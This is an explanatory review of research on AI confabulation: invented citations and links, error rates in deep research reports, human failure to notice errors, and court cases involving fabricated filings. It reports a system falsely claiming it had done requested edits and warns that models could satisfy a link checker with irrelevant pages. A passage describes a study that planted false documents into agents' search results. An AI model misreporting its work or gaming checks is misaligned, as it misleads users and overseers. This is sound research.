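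The researchers used plain prompts and supplied no documents. They don't state whether ChatGPT's web search was on, but the errors look like those of a model writing from memory. ChatGPT invented 6% of its references on depression, which has a very large literature, and 28–29% of those on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller ones. This fits the argument that models confabulate most about facts that are rare in their training text. However, each disorder had only two reviews, and references within a review are not independent, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

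The invented references were also hard to spot. GPT-4o gave 33 of them a DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to a paper online, and 21 of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A user who clicked one and saw a journal page could easily have concluded that the reference was genuine. Invented references have since spread into the scholarly literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 of them.

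### Links that never worked

Web search should make invented sources rarer, because the system can copy an address from a page it has found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested this on ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Their program requested every linked page and looked up the addresses of failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a failed link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline, if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

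The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. Multiplying each system's rate by its average number of links shows how many a reader would meet in one answer:

| System | Links per answer | Links that failed | Invented links | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
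| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% versus 4.8%). But they tested only two deep research systems, and Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the links in that group. OpenAI's system did better than the average search model. The result therefore reflects one Google product from 2025 more than deep research in general.

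The researchers suspect that Gemini's system combined pieces of real web addresses as it wrote, while OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had opened, but they couldn't inspect either system to check. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI Deep Research had once worked, which suggests that it was retrieving pages from a partly outdated index.

The researchers describe their rates of invention as conservative, but their method can also overstate them. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so they probably classed some real pages as invented.

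They also ran a larger test, in which three models answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields and gave 168,021 links. Overall, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The failure rate was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. For Claude it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers have particular reason to follow links. (These figures include stale links, so they don't mean that Claude invented 17% of its medical sources.)

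Dead links proved easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same check, so they could replace dead links before finishing an answer. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

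These figures count only links the tool confirmed as dead. It could not classify 10–20% of links because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of those in a real browser, about 11% still seemed not to work. Counting these would add roughly two percentage points to Claude's 0.8%.

The tool also only checks whether a cited page exists. A model that has to replace a dead link can pass the check with any working page on the subject, even if the page doesn't contain the claim. If developers train or prompt their systems only to avoid dead links, the reports could look better sourced but be harder to check.

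### Right, wrong and unknown

In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the statements in reports were true, including those without a citation. They had a language model invent 50 professionals and write research tasks that these people might need done, then kept 100 tasks that required extensive searching. Nine commercial systems each wrote a report on every task, nearly all in August and September 2025.

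An automated checker divided each report into parts and picked out statements about checkable matters such as numbers, dates, events and people. For each statement, it searched the web for evidence. It marked the statement right if the evidence supported it, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there was too little evidence to decide. The averages per report for six of the systems were:

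| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Wrong, of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 11% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 15% |

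An average report from OpenAI Deep Research thus contained about 46 checkable statements, of which 35 were right, 3 wrong and 8 unknown. The error rate per statement was 6% if every unknown statement was true, and 24% if every one was false. Even at 6%, nearly all of its reports would have contained an error, unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few of them.

DeepSeek had the fewest wrong statements per report, but its reports were also by far the shortest, and a larger share of its statements were wrong than of OpenAI's or Gemini's. The researchers nevertheless took the low count as a sign that DeepSeek avoids false claims.

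Every system had roughly two to four times as many unknown statements as wrong ones. A likely reason is that it takes more evidence to call a statement wrong. If a report makes up the size of the market for industrial glue in Portugal, the checker will probably find no page that contradicts the figure. Confabulations about obscure subjects can therefore be marked unknown. So can true statements, if the evidence is behind a paywall or if the report combined several sources and no single page contains the result.

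Wang and colleagues conclude that the main risk is weakly grounded claims, not outright errors. Their figures don't fully support this, because some of those claims may be outright errors that the checker couldn't detect.

The checker is also imperfect. Four experts judged 80 of the statements and agreed with it on 73%, counting wrong and unknown as the same verdict. An expert then re-examined 20 disputed statements with the help of GPT-5.2 and sided with the checker on 70% of them. That suggests the checker was more accurate than the experts, but it ran on GPT-5 mini, which is from the same family as GPT-5.2, so the two models could share mistakes.

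The study also compared the reports' accuracy with their quality. A language model scored quality on coverage, insight, clarity and similar traits, but not on factual accuracy. Manus had the highest share of correct statements but the second-lowest quality score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-highest quality score but the second-lowest share of correct statements. Gemini did well on both, but a reader who chose between reports by how thorough and well written they were could easily pick the less accurate one.

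### Requests from Perplexity's users

A language model wrote the tasks in DeepResearchEval. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark by the search company Perplexity, starts from requests that people sent to the company's deep research tool in September and October 2025. Perplexity sampled requests after which users showed signs of dissatisfaction, such as a thumbs-down, so they are harder than average. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and often broader. Experts including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts then wrote a checklist for each of the 100 final tasks, with 39 items on average.

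The best system was Perplexity's own, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citation quality, but 90.3% for presentation. Its reports therefore came much closer to what the experts wanted in presentation than in accuracy or citations.

The 67.9% is a score against a checklist, so it doesn't mean that 32% of the statements were false. An average task has 20.5 factual items, nearly all of which describe something a report should state correctly. A report loses the same points for omitting a required figure as for getting it wrong, and usually loses none for a false statement about something that isn't on the checklist. The score is thus more like Saturn's pass rate for financial advice, which also penalised omissions, than the shares of right and wrong statements in DeepResearchEval. A report can also lose points for citing a newspaper's accurate account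 of a court ruling instead of the ruling, because the citation items require primary documents.

The choice of grader makes a large difference as well. The same system's overall score was 75.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its reports, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three graders ranked it first, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. (A company that comes first on its own test deserves some suspicion. In Perplexity's favour, its staff sent checklists back for revision when its own system scored above 90%.)

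Newer models do better. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a public leaderboard, gives Claude Mythos 5 an overall score of 86.4% as of June 2026. Anthropic ran that test itself and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, so the score isn't comparable with Perplexity's 70.5%. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in nearly the same way, they scored 77.7% and 80.4%. Another company's test, with a stricter grader, gave Opus 4.8 58.8%.

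### Following a claim through the system

Scores for finished reports don't show where the errors came from. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines step-by-step records of systems at work and sorts the failures by type. The claim about the bypass could go wrong at any step.

In the search step, the system may use vague queries or stop before it finds the council's evaluation. It may also rely on the previews in search results without opening the pages. A preview might read "traffic down 30%" but omit the heading that identifies the figure as a forecast.

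In the reading step, a site may block the system, or the page may be a video that it can't process. The system can also retrieve the right passage and then fail to use it.

In the inference step, the system has to reconcile its sources. If a newspaper reports a fall of 30% and the final evaluation reports 12%, the system should work out why they differ. Yu and colleagues found that systems may instead rely on whichever source appeared early or most prominently.

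Finally, the model writes the report. If the user asked for a table with a figure for every year and the sources lack one year's figure, the model may supply it from memory. On long tasks it can also drift from the question, for instance to the history of road building.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how often different stages fail in three leading open-source systems. These systems divide the work among several agents, which are language models with separate jobs. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared up to about 200 of each agent's sentences with the material it had received. A sentence failed if the material didn't support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

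Condensing one page at a time was the safest step. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, only 3.8% of single-page extracts had lost context they needed. When AI-Q's searchers summarised several pages at once, 62.0% of sentences failed, as did 70.8% of sentences in the researchers' notes. A failed sentence may be true and merely lack a citation, but the pattern suggests that combining sources is much more error-prone than summarising them one by one.

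AI-Q's orchestrator failed less often, on 30.9% of sentences, but it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports. Much of what the other agents write never reaches the report, so their mistakes often do no harm. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims its material didn't support, and the rest were citation problems. More than half of all errors in the finished reports were therefore citation problems that the orchestrator introduced at the last stage. A user who followed those citations and found nothing might wrongly conclude that the model had invented the claim.

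Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points, a modest gain given that they removed a whole layer of paraphrase. The study covered only 20 tasks, and its automated labels matched human judgement on 76% of 50 sampled sentences, so the rates are approximate.

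### One misleading document

A false source can mislead even a system that cites it faithfully. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, blogs or posts, and carried the names of institutions of high, medium or low standing. To avoid misleading the public, the researchers added the documents to the systems' search results instead of publishing them online.

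On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when there was a planted document, and none did without one. The average covers six combinations of open-source software and language model, plus Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion as their own, so a report that mentioned it in order to refute it didn't count.

The misleading document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Reports adopted its conclusion 66.2% of the time when it was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Adding more misleading documents had little further effect. Timing mattered more. Reports adopted the conclusion 40.5% of the time when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and much more often when it arrived just before the model wrote the report.

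The most troubling result is that the models often relied on documents they could recognise as false when asked only to check them, if they were writing a report about something else. Before the experiment, five models with web search examined every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading. Three of the same models then powered the open-source systems in the test.

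Zhu and colleagues tried two defences: an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Each reduced adoption, as did using both, but neither eliminated it.

The 54.7% is the risk once a persuasive false document has appeared in the search results. The study doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, and its standard document was a difficult test because it was written like a research paper from a prestigious institution. Some of the false conclusions also concerned methods or findings that didn't exist, so the systems would have found few pages that contradicted them. DeepResearchEval's checker had the same problem with the statements it labelled unknown.

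### How accurately experts check claims

Most of these studies use language models as graders and check a sample of their verdicts against human ones, which assumes that the humans are right. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption in favourable conditions. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed research questions in areas where they had published. Deep research models wrote reports on the questions, and each specialist picked the three they felt most confident judging.

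The specialists then checked 40 important or risky claims from each report. The researchers had hidden other claims among these, and already knew which of the hidden ones were sound. About a fifth of the hidden claims were sound, and the rest contained planted errors such as a reversed cause and effect, a misattributed citation or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full pay.

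The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They therefore misjudged between about a quarter of the planted errors, if they got every sound claim wrong, and about half, if they got every sound claim right. The researchers designed the planted errors to resemble real failures of deep research systems, so the result applies to the kind of claim for which people most want an expert's opinion, rather than to simple facts.

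Experts did much better when they had evidence to weigh. Verifying a single claim in a long report can take hours, much of it spent finding the relevant papers. In later rounds, an AI checker gave its reasons when it disagreed with a recorded verdict, and the expert decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. The improvement came partly from the checkers, which became more capable from round to round, so it doesn't measure what experts can do alone.

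These results limit what agreement with human graders can prove about a checker's accuracy. If experts label 60.8% of difficult claims correctly, a checker that never made a mistake would agree with them only 60.8% of the time. Agreement was 73% in DeepResearchEval, and OpenAI reported 75% for its grader of GPT-5's claims. The disagreements could therefore reflect human mistakes as much as mistakes by the automated graders.

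Human grading is more reliable when the question has a short, known answer, or when experts write down beforehand what a full answer must contain, as the ISD researchers did for voting rules. A single expert's verdict is not reliable enough to be the final standard for claims that draw on a whole literature. Huang and colleagues therefore publish the reasons for each verdict in their benchmark, so that a later checker with better evidence can overturn it.

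## Experiments on whether people notice errors

Unlike surveys, experiments with planted or known errors can measure detection rates and overreliance directly.

### From actual errors to perceived ones

Users miss errors, but they also doubt claims that are correct. Let p be the true error rate, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct claims that a user wrongly doubts. The error rate that the user perceives is then

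p·d + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of claims are wrong, and that a user catches 30% of those and doubts 1% of the correct ones. The errors caught make up 3% of all claims and the false doubts another 0.9%, so the user perceives an error rate of about 4%. With the same invented values of d and f, other true rates give:

| True error rate | Errors noticed | Correct claims doubted | Perceived error rate |
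|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

When the true error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the perceived rate falls only threefold. In the bottom row, the user perceives more errors than there are, despite missing 70% of the real ones, because about three-quarters of the claims they doubt are correct. The perceived and true rates are equal at about 1.4%. People could therefore underrate a very accurate system and overrate a mediocre one while reading both the same way.

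In practice, the share of errors a reader catches (d) and the share of correct claims they doubt (f) both rise when the reader is more suspicious, so a useful experiment has to measure both.

### What readers infer from the text

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and this internal confidence is some indication of whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well the text conveys this confidence to readers.

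In total, 301 people in the US each read 40 answers from language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The companies have long since replaced all three models.

In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

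Readers also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the exam answers. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. Part of the overestimate comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the answers were right only 50–63% of the time, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

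In a further set of experiments, the researchers changed how the explanations sounded. Some opened with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and readers trusted the long ones more without becoming any better at separating right from wrong. (Even 115 words is tiny next to a deep research report, so the experiment doesn't show how far the effect extends.)

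Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that conveys its confidence accurately, by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, which can happen when readers correctly doubt an answer but don't know the right one. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time.

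Later work makes candid wording look harder to achieve. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models expressed likelihoods in words consistently but inaccurately, and did worst when describing uncertainty. Another experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), found that how finely an answer marks its uncertainty affects how much people rely on it and how they verify it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that they respond to errors when there are visible signs of them.

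### Judging answers that nobody could check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested which kinds of explanation help people who can't verify an answer themselves. They showed high school graduates answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

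The published accuracy figures make it possible to work out d and f for each group:

| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected (d) | Correct answers rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

People who saw only the answer rejected 43% of all answers, close to the true error rate of 50%, but they were almost as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one. A user may therefore have a roughly correct impression of how often a system errs but still be poor at telling which answers are wrong.

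Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help. Participants who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw two-sided arguments. The full-reasoning group accepted many more correct answers than the answer-only group and only slightly more wrong ones. Participants who saw two-sided arguments caught the most errors, but with 25 people per group, a gap of a few points could easily be chance. A more reliable finding is that every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, although participants knew that judging the answers was their whole task and earned money for judging correctly.

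### An answer in place of "I don't know"

Outside a laboratory, users decide whether to use an answer, but nobody asks them to mark it right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that decision, with 3,132 participants. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

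In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later one with 843 people, the researchers told half of the participants before every question that they would gain 10 cents for a right answer, lose 10 cents for a wrong one and keep their money if they declined:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
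| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

Financial incentives helped a little. With money at stake, people with access to AI asked for its advice less often, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still lost about six cents per question on average, and they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

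Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as for a model that loses a point for each wrong answer. In an experiment that also recorded confidence, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average and were right 17% of the time. Their decision to answer was reasonable given their confidence, but their confidence was much too high.

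The experiments are better evidence of how few signs there are that an answer is wrong than of irrational trust. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right can reasonably trust it about a film, and several newer models answered many of these questions correctly.

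The effect also appeared when people were shown the AI's answer without asking for it, as happens with summaries above search results. Of those with no money at stake, 1% declined to answer, compared with 35% of those who saw no AI answer.

### Who checks, and what checking achieves

Unlike the previous experiments, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) built a search engine into the task. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Half of them got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got a warm one that gave the same answers rewritten with emojis and opening with "Amazing question!"

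Checking turned out to be mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. The 41% who always looked something up is close to the 38% who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify, although the people in this experiment knew that the extension was recording them. (Many others quit when they learned that they would have to install it, so those who stayed may not be typical.)

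People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to send the same chatbot another message, in effect asking it to check itself. People were more likely to open web pages when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Participants often said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but wrong answers evidently didn't sound wrong often enough for people to check them more than right ones.

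People who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with wrong answers more often. This seems to conflict with what interviewees told Gaba and colleagues, which was that they could spot errors on subjects they knew. But hardly anyone in this experiment claimed much familiarity, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. People who knew about chatbots and understood terms such as "retrieval-augmented generation" checked answers no more often than others but did better when the chatbot was wrong, presumably because they were better at judging what they found.

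Visiting ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, in large part because of the questions. The researchers wrote most of them around facts on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. For example, many pages say elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, although dolphins had done so in an earlier study. A quick search for such a question will often turn up pages that repeat the chatbot's mistake. Searching would surely help more with questions that have one well-documented answer.

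Consulting a second AI source, such as another chatbot or a search summary, was associated with higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues recommend it as a defence against overreliance. But while people who tended to use other AI sources were more accurate overall, they were no more accurate on the questions where they used them most, so the association could reflect the kind of person who consults several chatbots. The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, which is when a user needs a second source, consulting another AI made no statistically detectable difference. Two systems can also make the same mistake, as all six models did about undated postal ballots in Pennsylvania.

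Participants were more likely to agree with wrong answers from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. The odds were about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for trust, familiarity and other factors. Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained their choices, and four of them viewed it negatively, so the tone probably had its effect without most people noticing.

It's less clear that warmth particularly increases agreement with wrong answers. Agreement with right answers rose by nearly as much, and the increase only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). The simplest reading is that friendliness makes people more agreeable in general, which helps when the chatbot is right and does harm when it is wrong. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce the share of correct responses to questions the chatbot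 got wrong. With four options to choose from, some of the people who rejected its answer picked a different wrong one.

### Refusals and warnings

A system that declines to answer when it is unsure could be more helpful to its users. It might also seem more credible, since users may assume it has thought about the questions it does answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this on 599 people, who each rated 18 replies to general questions on health, law and similar subjects. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions. Half of the other replies were right and the rest were wrong.

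Refusals had no measurable effect on how accurate participants found the other answers. On a five-point scale, they rated right answers about 0.8 points higher than wrong ones whether the system refused often, rarely or never. The averages imply ratings of roughly 3.9 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones, which puts the typical wrong answer slightly above the middle of the scale.

Participants did not assume that a system that declined some questions would be more accurate on the rest, and in this experiment they were right. The researchers had chosen which questions the system would decline, and half of its remaining answers were wrong in every condition. A real model that abstains when it is unsure would be more accurate on the questions it does answer. The experiment leaves open whether people would notice this after weeks of use.

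People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. They rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding confabulation, much as tests that score only accuracy do.

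*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment by some of the same researchers, tested the effect of warnings. GPT-3.5 wrote true, subtly false and blatantly false answers to questions. One question was what colour the Sun is when seen from space, and the three answers were white, a "pale violet hue" and neon green. Half of the 419 participants were warned with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

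| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers without making them doubt true ones, so in the formula it raises d without raising f. But the effect was small, and weaker for the subtle falsehoods that people most needed help with. The experiment is also dated, because its false answers came from a 2023 model told to make things up. Each participant saw the warning 18 times in one sitting, so the results can't show whether people would still read it after a year of daily use.

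### Counting errors afterwards

In most of these experiments, people judge one answer at a time, but a user's overall view of a system depends on how many errors they remember. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) compared the number of errors people reported with the number that occurred. The task was very different from looking up facts. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people gave spoken commands to a system running on GPT-5.2, which rearranged an office, restyled a loft and added buildings to a city. They counted an edit as a confabulation if it conflicted with the instruction or with common sense, for example by putting an armchair inside a table. Chen and Kristensson reviewed all 1,612 exchanges and found confabulations in 27%.

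| Scene | Exchanges with a confabulation | Median number per person | Median number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft | 11% | 1 | 0 |
| Office | 24% | 6 | 2 |
| City | 41% | 10.5 | 4 |

In the loft, where confabulations were rare, people who encountered more of them generally reported more (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match in order). In the office and the city, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.30, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few people. Chen and Kristensson infer that people lose track of errors beyond a certain number.

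That is plausible, but participants gave their counts only after finishing each scene, so they may have noticed errors and forgotten them, or counted a recurring fault only once. Although they undercounted badly, as a group they still put the three scenes in the right order, with the city worse than the loft.

Participants were better at recognising kinds of error than at counting errors. In the city, 21 of 24 people reported misplaced objects. In the loft, only 7 of the 12 people whose commands the system had misread reported this, perhaps because a "warm, cosy" style has no fixed standard to compare with. Eleven people also complained that the city system had left out objects, although it never did. Some of them had apparently overlooked buildings that it had put in the wrong place, and so mistook misplaced buildings for missing ones.

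Errors in research answers are probably harder to notice than errors in a virtual scene. A false date looks just like a true one, while a user can see that a building is in the middle of a road and knows what they asked for. However, readers of a report have more time and can search, which these users could not do from inside a headset. The counts are therefore a poor estimate of how many factual errors people miss. They do cast doubt on using a person's recollection of "a couple of mistakes" in place of a count, even when the mistakes were easy to see.

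In 28 exchanges, the system's reply falsely stated that it had already done what the user wanted. This kind of false statement about the scene was the closest parallel to an error in a research answer. Anyone who relied on the reply without looking at the room would have believed it.

### Unable to see errors, or unwilling to check

People may accept a wrong answer because nothing about it looks wrong, or because they judge that checking it isn't worth the effort. Better cues in the text would help in the first case, and easier checks or higher stakes would help in the second.

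Splitting the detection rate into parts makes the difference clearer. Let g be the chance that a reader spots an error from the text alone, c the chance that they check an answer that looked fine, and s the chance that a check exposes the error. Then

d = g + (1 − g)·c·s.

With invented values of g = 20%, c = 25% and s = 50%, the detection rate is 30%, as in the example at the start. If the reader checked everything, the rate would rise to 60%, and the reader would still miss the other 40% of errors.

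There is good evidence that people often miss errors. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about half of the wrong answers when their only task was to judge them. Even specialists missed many planted errors when they checked research reports in their own fields.

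Some results suggest that s can also be low. Looking at ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate on the questions that Yazan and colleagues chose. In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, mostly with help from a model or retrieved passages. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate, and when people judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 60%.

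People also sometimes miss errors because they put little effort into checking. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a payment of ten cents was enough to make people consult AI less and get more answers right, so some of the errors people made without the payment came from not trying very hard. In the experiment on warmth, nearly a third of the participants never opened an ordinary web page, although a search was one click away. The clearest support comes from earlier research reviewed by Müller and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easier to verify, but not when they merely looked authoritative. Making answers easier to verify would not have helped if people had been incapable of finding the errors.

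The satisfaction ratings in the refusal experiment complicate both explanations, because people rated wrong answers as less accurate but still preferred them to no answer. People may sometimes accept errors because they would rather have a doubtful answer than none, and not out of blindness or laziness.

Inability to see errors is the better supported of the two explanations, and it partly explains the other, unwillingness to check. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an answer has little reason to spend ten minutes checking it, which would explain why participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

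The results could be different at work. Several of these experiments gave people no practical way to check answers, so they could only have found that people fail to see errors, rather than fail to check for them. The largest reward for a correct judgement was 25 cents. A pharmacist looking up a dose has far more to lose and may check much more often than the participants did, but higher stakes would not make a wrong dose easier to recognise by sight.

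## Confabulations that reached courts and publications

Lawyers and scientists have more at stake than the participants in those experiments, who could lose only a few cents. A lawyer who files an invented case can lose a job, and a scientist's name stays on a faulty paper permanently. Court rulings and published papers therefore provide another kind of evidence, because they include confabulations that got past people who had a duty to catch them.

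### The court database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions on AI-fabricated material in April 2025. The collection had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

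The database has separate categories for invented sources, false quotations and misrepresentations of real sources. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, involved all three. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

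Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. So fewer than half of the cases are evidence about professionals. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October (68%) were American. The share is this high partly because American court records are easy to search.

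The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, but some of it will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent quarters. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

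### Why the cases don't give an error rate

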